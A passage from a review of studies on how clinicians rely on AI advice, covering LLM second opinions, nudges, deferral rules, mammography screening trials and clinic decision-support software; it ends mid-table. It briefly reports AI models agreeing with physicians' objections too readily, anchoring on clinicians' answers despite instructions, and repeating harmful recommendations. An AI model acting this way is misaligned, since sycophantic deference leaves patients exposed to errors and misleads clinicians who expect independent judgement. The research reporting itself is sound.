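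Seventy physicians in the United States took part between December 2024 and January 2025, almost all in internal medicine and more than half still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases, the same ones that Goh and colleagues used in their diagnostic trial.

| | Mean score | Gain over conventional resources (95% confidence interval) | Mean time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
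| Conventional resources only | 75% | | |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) | 688 seconds |
| AI as first opinion | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | | |

The two workflows did not differ significantly in total score (3.0 points in favour of AI first, −1.7 to 7.6) or in time. When the investigators excluded six physicians who had not followed the second-opinion procedure, that workflow took significantly longer, by 92 seconds per case. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most to a patient.

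This result favours showing the AI's answer first, but the groups differed in more than order. The comparison appeared automatically in the second-opinion workflow, except in the 10% of cases where the AI left it out, and only on request in the other. The trial also included no deliberately wrong recommendations, so physicians generally benefited from following the AI's advice. If the AI had been less accurate, the order that made its advice more persuasive might have led to worse results.

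The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the second-opinion group, so part of that group's improvement may be due to a second look at the case. Those physicians may also have put less effort into a first answer that they could revise.

The AI alone scored 87%. Physicians closed about 57% of the gap between their unaided score and the AI's when the AI's opinion came second, and 82% when it came first. Physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial had closed about 13%. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the larger gain, because the AI alone and the physicians without it had scored about the same in both trials. But only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience may also have helped. The trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, which would have shown how much the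 design contributed.

The conversation records suggest that many physicians accepted the AI's suggestions without discussing them. In the second-opinion group, 14 of 43 physicians typed nothing beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed at least one answer. In the first-opinion group, 3 of 27 typed nothing beyond the required input. Physicians in the second-opinion group also thanked the AI or praised its ideas more often.

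Physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI as a second opinion. Nearly all the physicians said the recommendations had made them more confident, probably including most of those whose answers got worse.

One physician in the first-opinion group did notice that the AI had wrongly reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C). When the physician objected, the AI immediately agreed and thanked the physician. That was harmless here because the physician was right, but an AI that agrees as easily with a mistaken physician is of little use as a second opinion.

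### Why a second opinion should be independent

Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore the physician's answers in its own analysis, but it does not seem to have done so. Across the 58 cases they examined, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent analysis 48% of the time when it had received the physician's answers, and 3% of the time when it had not.

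*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this influence in simulations with 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers tested 21 variants of eight models, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each variant analysed each case first without a clinician's notes, then with notes from an expert whose list of diagnoses included the right one, and then with notes from a misguided clinician whose list did not.

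The expert's notes made all 21 variants more likely to include the right diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain may come from copying, since the notes contained the answer. The misguided notes lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, significantly so for 14 variants. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while the best variants of Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. More reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, and Qwen3's from 11.7 to 3.9, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such pattern.

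The misguided notes also recommended harmful next steps, which clinicians had rated by how much harm they could cause. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the recommendations that could lead to a patient's death, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. A doctor who proposes a dangerous test and then finds it in the AI's plan may take the agreement as confirmation.

A second opinion is less useful when it is influenced by the first, as an invented example shows. Suppose a doctor is right about 70 of every 100 patients, and an independent AI gives the same diagnosis in 90% of the cases where she is right and 10% of those where she is wrong. They agree in 66 cases, and she is right in 63 of them, so agreement should raise her confidence from 70% to about 95%. Now suppose the AI reads her diagnosis first, and agrees in 97% of the cases where she is right and 50% of those where she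 is wrong. They agree in about 83 cases, and she is right in about 68 of them, so agreement should raise her confidence only to about 82%. The AI also disagrees with only 15 of her 30 wrong diagnoses, compared with 27 when it worked independently.

The software can solve this problem simply by having the AI analyse the case in a separate conversation, without the doctor's answer, and storing the result until she has recorded her own. Neither can then anchor on the other's answer. The stored analysis should stay visible during later discussion, because Lopez and colleagues found that even otherwise resistant models sometimes accepted a clinician's mistaken arguments.

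Other measures can help when doctors have already typed in their opinion. In tests with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, telling the models explicitly that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misguided notes, while the models still benefited from expert notes. Lopez and colleagues also ran each case 20 times and kept only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs, which takes more computing time but no extra time from the doctor. Across all variants, this lowered the average repetition rate of potentially fatal recommendations from 32.1% to 5.3%.

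### Prompts to think before accepting advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 online participants, who were not clinicians. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended substitutes and explained them. In one design, participants had to click to see the recommendation. In another, they answered first and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

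Participants who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the recommendation and explanation immediately. But they still followed it in some cases where they would have done better alone, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the designs than people who don't, although the second group may need the help more.

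Experiments in health care have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with biased AI recommendations. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of those recommendations, particularly among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering first protects doctors from a failing AI. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording, while the others listened and answered first. Everyone had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60%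 of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, a further sign that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. In the last ten, the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice was right in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for the other group. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but answering first showed no sign of the expected benefit. This group's first answers did not become less accurate over time, so participants gave up right answers when the AI contradicted them.

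They may have had a good reason, given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, she should consider the AI six times as likely to be right as she is whenever they disagree. Making her think harder about a single heart sound does little to correct a false belief about the AI's accuracy.

The frequency of disagreement was a better clue. A participant would disagree with the AI in about 22% of cases if both accuracy figures were true, but in 80% if the AI were always wrong. Few participants seem to have concluded that the AI had become less reliable. Only six of the 48 said so without being asked, and participants' confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI.

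### The Lahore trial of accuracy figures and colours

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial that gave physicians both general information about the AI's accuracy and a warning about each case. The 72 physicians, who had been trained to use LLMs, assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

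When a physician in the treatment group opened a recommendation, she first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test questions. Below that, next to the recommendation, she saw a coloured light and the average rating, as a percentage, from three LLMs from different families. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. Even a green light came with a standard warning. Physicians in the control group saw the recommendations without any of this.

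The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9). This average combines the three cases with wrong advice and the three with right advice, so it does not show how the nudge affected each kind. If physicians benefited only in the cases with wrong advice, their scores in those cases rose by about 15 points. If the orange and red lights also made them reject some right advice, lowering their scores in those cases by 4 points, the gain with wrong advice was about 19 points. Green lights could also have helped by encouraging physicians to accept right advice. A hospital needs the separate figures because most recommendations would be right in practice, and a small loss on those could outweigh a large gain on the rest.

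The lights also gave physicians new information, since three other models had in effect reviewed the recommendation. The trial therefore cannot show whether physicians thought more carefully or simply followed the lights. A third group that saw only a reminder to check the advice would help distinguish these explanations.

Errors planted by investigators may also be easier for other LLMs to detect than the mistakes an LLM actually makes. If ChatGPT misjudges a case because it is unusual or because the description omits a key finding, the other models may make the same mistake and produce a green light. The nudge is promising because it directs attention to particular cases and adds almost no reading time, but its value in a hospital depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

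### Rules that assign each case to the AI or the clinician

All of these procedures leave the clinician to decide whether to accept the advice. With deferral, a rule set in advance determines from the AI's score whether to use the AI's decision or the clinician's. To build this rule, a hospital collects past cases for which it has the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the correct answer. It groups the cases by score and calculates how often the AI and the clinician were right in each group. The AI then scores each new case, and the software uses the AI's decision if the AI was right more often than the clinician in that score group. Otherwise, it sends the case to the clinician.

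The table gives an invented example with 1,000 chest X-rays.

| AI score | Number of X-rays | AI right | Clinician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 98% | 95% | AI |
| Middle | 250 | 65% | 80% | Clinician |
| High | 150 | 93% | 90% | AI |

The AI alone would be right on 890 X-rays and the clinician alone on 905. The rule gives about 928 right answers, so it achieves complementary performance without the clinician ever having to judge whether the AI is right.

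Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) developed a deferral system of this kind called CoDoC. It learns from the AI's scores, the clinicians' decisions and the confirmed diagnoses, without needing the images. On past mammograms from a British screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than two radiologists with an arbiter for disagreements, without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5–15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested, again without missing more cases.

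The tuberculosis results show that a rule can't always find a useful way to divide cases between the AI and the clinician. If the clinician is better than the AI at every score, the rule sends every case to her. CoDoC's results also come from decisions that clinicians had already made in their ordinary work, so they show what would have happened if clinicians had read the remaining cases as well as before.

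Developers can also train the AI for this division of cases. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wilder and colleagues on detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. The program in that study learned to do best on the cases where pathologists were weakest, and to identify cases it should leave to them.

### Whether AI should decide some cases alone

The main argument for letting AI decide alone is that a human reviewer can make a good system's decisions worse. Schlicker and colleagues' AI was right in 90% of cases, but participants who had its help were right in only 81%. Fogliato and colleagues' AI was 94% accurate, while the radiologists who had its help were 90–91% accurate. Agarwal and colleagues recommend sending most cases to either the radiologist or the AI, because radiologists were bad at combining the AI's information with their own. If a hospital knows that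 the AI does better than clinicians on some group of patients, asking a clinician to approve each decision may reduce accuracy as well as take more time.

This argument depends on the rule remaining valid. Suppose the hospital in the example installs a new scanner, and the AI's accuracy on low-score X-rays falls from 98% to 90%. The rule now gives about 880 right answers, fewer than the clinician would have given alone, and nobody looks at the 600 low-score images. The hospital could have clinicians check a random sample. With the correct answers for 100 of these X-rays, it would expect to find about two AI errors before the change and ten after. An alarm triggered by six or more errors would miss this change about 6% of the time, and would sound falsely less than 2% of the time if accuracy had not changed. For a rare disease, the sample would have to be much larger, because most of the images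 would show no disease for the AI to miss.

A score also leaves out much of what a clinician knows. A woman who has felt a lump needs further tests even if the AI gives her mammogram a low score. A hospital would therefore have to exclude some patients from automatic decisions, whatever their scores.

The objection about responsibility is partly moral. If the AI clears an image that no clinician has seen, no clinician can explain the decision to the patient. But a clinician who approves hundreds of low-score images in a hurry can't explain much either, and her signature may only hide that the AI made the decision. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share accountability, partly because they can detect failures across many patients that a single physician would miss. For a deferral rule, this would mean a named person approves the threshold, monitors the results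 and has the authority to switch the system off.

The clinicians would be left with the harder cases. If a middle-score X-ray takes three minutes to read and the others take one, removing 75% of the X-rays saves only half the reading time. A day of difficult images may also tire clinicians more, and knowing that the AI could not settle any of these cases may change their judgement. A hospital should therefore measure their accuracy again after it introduces the rule, instead of assuming it will match the 80% from past records.

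Letting the AI order more tests would be safer than letting it clear patients, because false alarms are discovered much sooner than missed cancers. But most of the time savings come from clearing patients, because nearly all of the women screened are healthy. As a compromise, some screening programmes have one radiologist instead of two read the examinations with low AI scores.

The table compares the procedures as researchers have tested them. None of these experiments affected the care of real patients.

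| Procedure | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Clinician's time | Tested on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing AI flags (Fogliato) | Slightly less | Slightly more | No clear difference | No |
| Answer before seeing a failing AI (Schlicker) | No reduction | Not measured separately | Probably longer | No |
| Consult an LLM second instead of first (Everett) | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | About 1 to 1.5 minutes longer per case | No |
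| Click, wait or answer first (Buçinca) | Less, among laypeople | Unclear | 30 seconds longer if made to wait | No |
| Accuracy figure and coloured lights (Lahore) | Unclear, but higher overall score | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Deferral (CoDoC) | None where the AI decides alone | None where the AI decides alone | 66% less work in breast screening | No, only on past records |

A doctor who spent an extra 92 seconds on each of 20 patients a day would need about half an hour more. She could save most of that time if the software asked for a first answer only in the kinds of case where past records show that clinicians often abandon right answers. To identify those cases, the hospital would need records of what clinicians thought before they saw the advice, which it could collect by asking for a first answer in a random sample of cases.

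## Trials and records from hospitals and screening programmes

Clinicians in hospitals and screening programmes use AI advice on patients whose diagnosis nobody knows yet. Disease is much rarer than in most reader studies, so most warnings are false alarms. Clinicians also have a queue of patients to get through, and their mistakes can harm those patients. That risk may make them more careful, or just quicker to order another test. It can take years to learn the correct diagnosis. The Swedish trial MASAI enrolled its last woman in December 2022, but Gommers and colleagues published its main result only in January 2026, because they had to wait for the cancers that screening had missed to be found.

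A screening workflow can find more cancers even if nobody in it catches the AI's errors. Suppose 700 of 100,000 women have breast cancer, and radiologists without AI find 500 of them. A new program flags 560 of the 700. In one department, radiologists recall all 560 flagged women with cancer and find none of the other 140. In a second department, they find 520 of the flagged cancers and 40 of the others. Both departments find 560 cancers, 60 more than before, so they would score the same in a trial. But if the program got worse and flagged only 400 of the 700, and radiologists found the same shares of flagged and unflagged cancers as before, the first department would find 400 cancers and the second about 457.

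### Early computer-aided detection

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms in 1998. These programs, which predate deep learning, marked spots that resembled a tumour or suspicious calcifications. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram first, then display the marks and look at those spots again. They were to keep any finding they had already made, even if the program had not marked it. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, increased its payments for the software in 2002, and radiologists were soon using it for most screening mammograms in the United States.

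Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily be due to chance, and radiologists found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms (4.20, compared with 4.15 before).

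Eight years later, Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when radiologists had more experience with the software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* covers 271 radiologists and more than 600,000 examinations. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Among the 107 radiologists who read some examinations with the software and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it.

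False marks probably explain much of the earlier result. If the software places two false marks on each examination and 4 in 1,000 women have cancer, a radiologist sees about 500 false marks for every woman with cancer, and would have found most of those cancers without the software. But false marks do not explain why sensitivity fell among the 107 radiologists. Lehman and colleagues pointed to earlier evidence that radiologists overlook a visible tumour more often when the software leaves it unmarked, which would be an omission error. Neither study randomised the use of the software or compared individual marks with radiologists' decisions, so this explanation remains untested.

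### MASAI: sorting, scores and marks

The MASAI investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading without it. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that Transpara version 1.7 scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists in this group saw the score for every examination and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on the suspicious areas.

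The table combines results from Gommers and colleagues and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* is the source for recalls among the first 80,033 women.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
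| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled (interim result) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | |

The investigators decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher with AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. About 11 fewer women had interval cancers in the AI group, out of roughly 53,000 in each group. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38, compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

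The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the other 1.2 might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Earlier detection would produce this pattern, but some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm. If AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the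 next round.

Sorting reduced the number of readings by 44%, from 2 per woman to about 1.12 on average, so about 12% of examinations still had two readers. Sorting alone can't explain the extra cancers found, because no woman had more readers than in the control group and most had fewer. It should even have led radiologists to miss a few cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian data, found that version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. In a workflow like MASAI's, only one radiologist would have read the examinations for the other 13%.

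The extra detections must therefore come from the way radiologists read the images. In MASAI, they saw the AI's score and marks, and those who read the high-risk worklist also knew that cancer was more common in it. MASAI introduced all of these changes together. In ScreenTrustCAD, where radiologists did not see the AI result while reading, one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and two radiologists and the AI found 8% more, compared with a gain of 29% in MASAI. This suggests that radiologists benefit from seeing the AI output, but the two studies used different programs and thresholds. To separate the effects, investigators could randomise women to four groups: sorting and marks, sorting alone, marks alone, and neither.

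Radiologists in MASAI dismissed most high scores. About 12% of women had a score of 10, but they recalled only 2.2% of all women. It is less clear how well the radiologists caught cancers with low scores. The investigators could run Transpara on the control group's images and compare the share of low-score cancers that radiologists found in each group. If that share was smaller with AI, the radiologists had probably relied too much on low scores, although having one reader instead of two would also reduce it.

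The software has changed since MASAI. In the Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). The newer version would send more cancers to two readers, but it does not seem to flag more of the cancers that radiologists miss.

### PRAIM: how radiologists answered the safety net

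PRAIM is the German study of Vara MG, the program with the "normal" tag and the safety-net alert. Two radiologists read each examination, and either or both could use the AI viewer. Eisemann and colleagues counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one radiologist used the viewer. If either radiologist found the images suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

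After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The adjustment matters because the unadjusted recall rate was higher with AI (44.5, compared with 38.4). Some radiologists had used the AI viewer to read examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because it could enlarge all four images at once. Eisemann and colleagues therefore gave most weight to groups of radiologists who often read both with and without AI. They tested the method with simulations and a placebo analysis, which found almost no effect where there should have been none. This makes the result credible, but randomisation would have been more reliable.

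About half of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which was not a statistically significant increase.

The study is unusual in recording how radiologists responded to individual warnings. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw. The consensus conference recalled 541 of the women whose alerts were accepted, and 204 of them had cancer. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, nearly as large as the whole estimated gain in cancer detection. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have found some of them.

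The outcomes for the women in the 1,156 examinations where radiologists rejected the alert are still unknown. The RAIR depends on how many of them had cancer. If 20 did, it would be 204 out of 224, or 91%. If 100 did, it would be 67%. The RSR depends less on this figure. Radiologists accepted 873 alerts that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, so in these two cases they would have kept their right answer after about 55–57% of wrong alerts. RAIR and RSR would add up to more than 1 in both cases. The sum would fall to 1, giving no sign that radiologists could tell right alerts from wrong ones, only if about one in five rejected alerts had been right.

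The consensus conference also corrected many of the radiologists' errors. Radiologists had apparently accepted a wrong alert for 873 women, and the conference recalled 337 of them. If these recalls are counted as the final errors, the team reached the right decision in about 83% of cases with a wrong alert. A department with no second reader or conference would not have this protection.

The evidence on "normal" tags is more worrying but weaker. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software rated normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000. Less careful reading could explain the difference, but radiologists with AI recalled slightly more of these women (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8), which does not suggest carelessness. The difference could also have arisen because radiologists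 switched to the standard viewer when they noticed something suspicious, or by chance, since there were so few cancers.

In the AI group, checking the examinations rated normal led to 1,905 recalls for the 20 cancers. At the measured average of 39 seconds each, reading these examinations once takes about 1,700 hours, or more than 80 hours per cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software had cleared all of them without a reader, radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read, the recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining, harder examinations as accurately as before, and it does not account for cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

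### An LLM safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult software uses GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. When an officer fills in a field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another, the software automatically sends the notes so far to the model. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks a comment that she can open or ignore. A red warning pops up, and she must acknowledge it before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

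Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, analysed nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the software to about half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the rest, it ran in "shadow mode", recording the colours without displaying them. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had AI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

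The first two columns of the table show error rates in the main study period, calculated from the published reductions. The other two show how often the physicians found an error when the model's last response was green or red.

| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Last response green | Last response red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 14.5% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 30.7% | 29.4% |
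| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 20.5% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 33.6% | 68.1% |

Clinicians with AI made fewer errors of all four kinds. Errors in history, diagnosis and treatment were less common after a green response than after a red one, but errors in tests were about as common after either. Even among treatment plans that ended in green, a third contained an error. Investigators could use the shadow-mode records to test whether the green tick makes clinicians less careful. They could compare errors in visits where clinicians saw the tick with errors in visits where the software would have displayed it.

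Physicians rated the visits from clinicians' notes, which were longer with AI. Part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better documentation of the same care. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. If their disagreements were random, they would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. Visits also took longer with AI, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

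At first, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. The AI's last response was red in 35–40% of visits in both groups, although only one group could see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, and told each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with AI and stayed near 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was also larger after these changes (12.7%, compared with 4.3% in the first month).

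This shows that training and feedback can reduce underreliance on warnings. But fewer red warnings do not always mean better care, because a clinician can clear a warning by adding a sentence that changes the model's output or by following bad advice, as well as by correcting the treatment. One clinician complained that the software gave red warnings about injections even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A clinic that rewards fewer red warnings should also check a sample of the changes that clinicians make.

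Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients may also be poor judges of treatment, because 7.9% of those who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones.

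In the 12 safety reports, Korom and colleagues found no case where the AI's advice had caused harm. The reports include two deaths that the warnings might have helped prevent. One patient was a young adult with chest pain in the group whose clinicians could not see the warnings. The other was an infant with low oxygen in the AI group. The software had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warning. This case occurred early in the study, when red warnings did not appear reliably.

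### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

In a second study in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. An expert panel decided which cases qualified without knowing which group the clinician was in.

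Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The estimated effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (from 13 fewer to one more). The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admission or death would take more than 100,000 patients.

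The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI. Better-rated decisions may not change outcomes much within two weeks, because many patients recover in that time whatever the clinician does. The control group may also have learned from the software, since some of its clinicians had probably used AI Consult until the earlier study ended, only four days before this trial began.

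The most direct evidence on reliance comes from 1,000 red warnings that the panel reviewed. The panel rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases.

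Most of the 716 unjustified responses were underreliance. Even if every decision to follow the advice fully was unjustified, at least 521 of the responses involved ignoring some or all of it. Following unsafe or inappropriate advice could explain at most 42 of them. But the panel reviewed only red warnings, so these figures do not measure how often clinicians relied on a green tick when something was wrong.

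Clinicians may have had practical reasons for ignoring good advice. During earlier development, Penda found that warnings often came after a clinician had explained the plan to the patient, when changing it was awkward. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered no extra incentives to act on warnings, so its results are closer to what a clinic could expect from installing the software alone. According to Agweyu and colleagues, the software cost about four US cents per patient, less than the estimated 15 cents saved on antibiotics, but the four-cent figure does not include the full cost of running it.

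### Warnings that clinicians override

Hospitals have used medication alerts for much longer than AI advice. These alerts follow fixed rules and warn about allergies, drug interactions or doses. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them. Clinicians who see many irrelevant alerts may stop reading them, which researchers call alert fatigue.

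Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert, however. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians had overridden 53%. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, but the reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. Many of the allergy alerts were probably unnecessary, while clinicians were wrongly dismissing about two thirds of the kidney alerts. A hospital that tried to lower its override rate for all alerts could make clinicians change good prescriptions.

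Weak predictions can lead to the same problem. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic patient records company Epic, which warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At a threshold that Epic recommended, the model would have produced alerts in 18% of stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in other studies.

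About 7% of patients in the Michigan study had sepsis, so an alert raised the probability of sepsis only from 7% to 12%. A nurse who gave such alerts little attention might be responding sensibly to their low accuracy, but she may also ignore the ones that are right. Wong and colleagues compared the alerts with patients' diagnoses, not with what clinicians did after them, so their study explains why clinicians might ignore alerts but does not measure how often they do.

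In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals train on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The AUC was much higher, between 0.82 and 0.92, but the model still produced a great many alerts, most of them false. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them and only 10% of the others. It produces 24 correct alerts and 97 false ones, so four out of five alerts are false even though the model distinguishes the two groups well.

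An alert can also be correct but too late to help. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that the inputs to the second version of the model include the medicines a patient has received. If a doctor suspects an infection and starts antibiotics, the treatment may therefore raise the score. She then learns nothing new from the alert and can ignore it without harm. A hospital can recognise such cases only if it knows what the doctor thought and did before the alert.

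### What a hospital would have to record

To measure reliance, researchers must have a log of the clinician's judgement before the advice, the advice itself, the clinician's final decision and the outcome. The log should include cases where the software raised no concern, because omission errors can't be detected without them. It should also record the software version. During PRAIM, Vara updated its program ten times and its underlying AI models three times, so an average over the whole study may not describe any one version.

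The table shows what each study recorded about individual decisions.

| Study | Judgement before the advice | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton; Lehman | No | Only whether software was in use | Yes | Yes |
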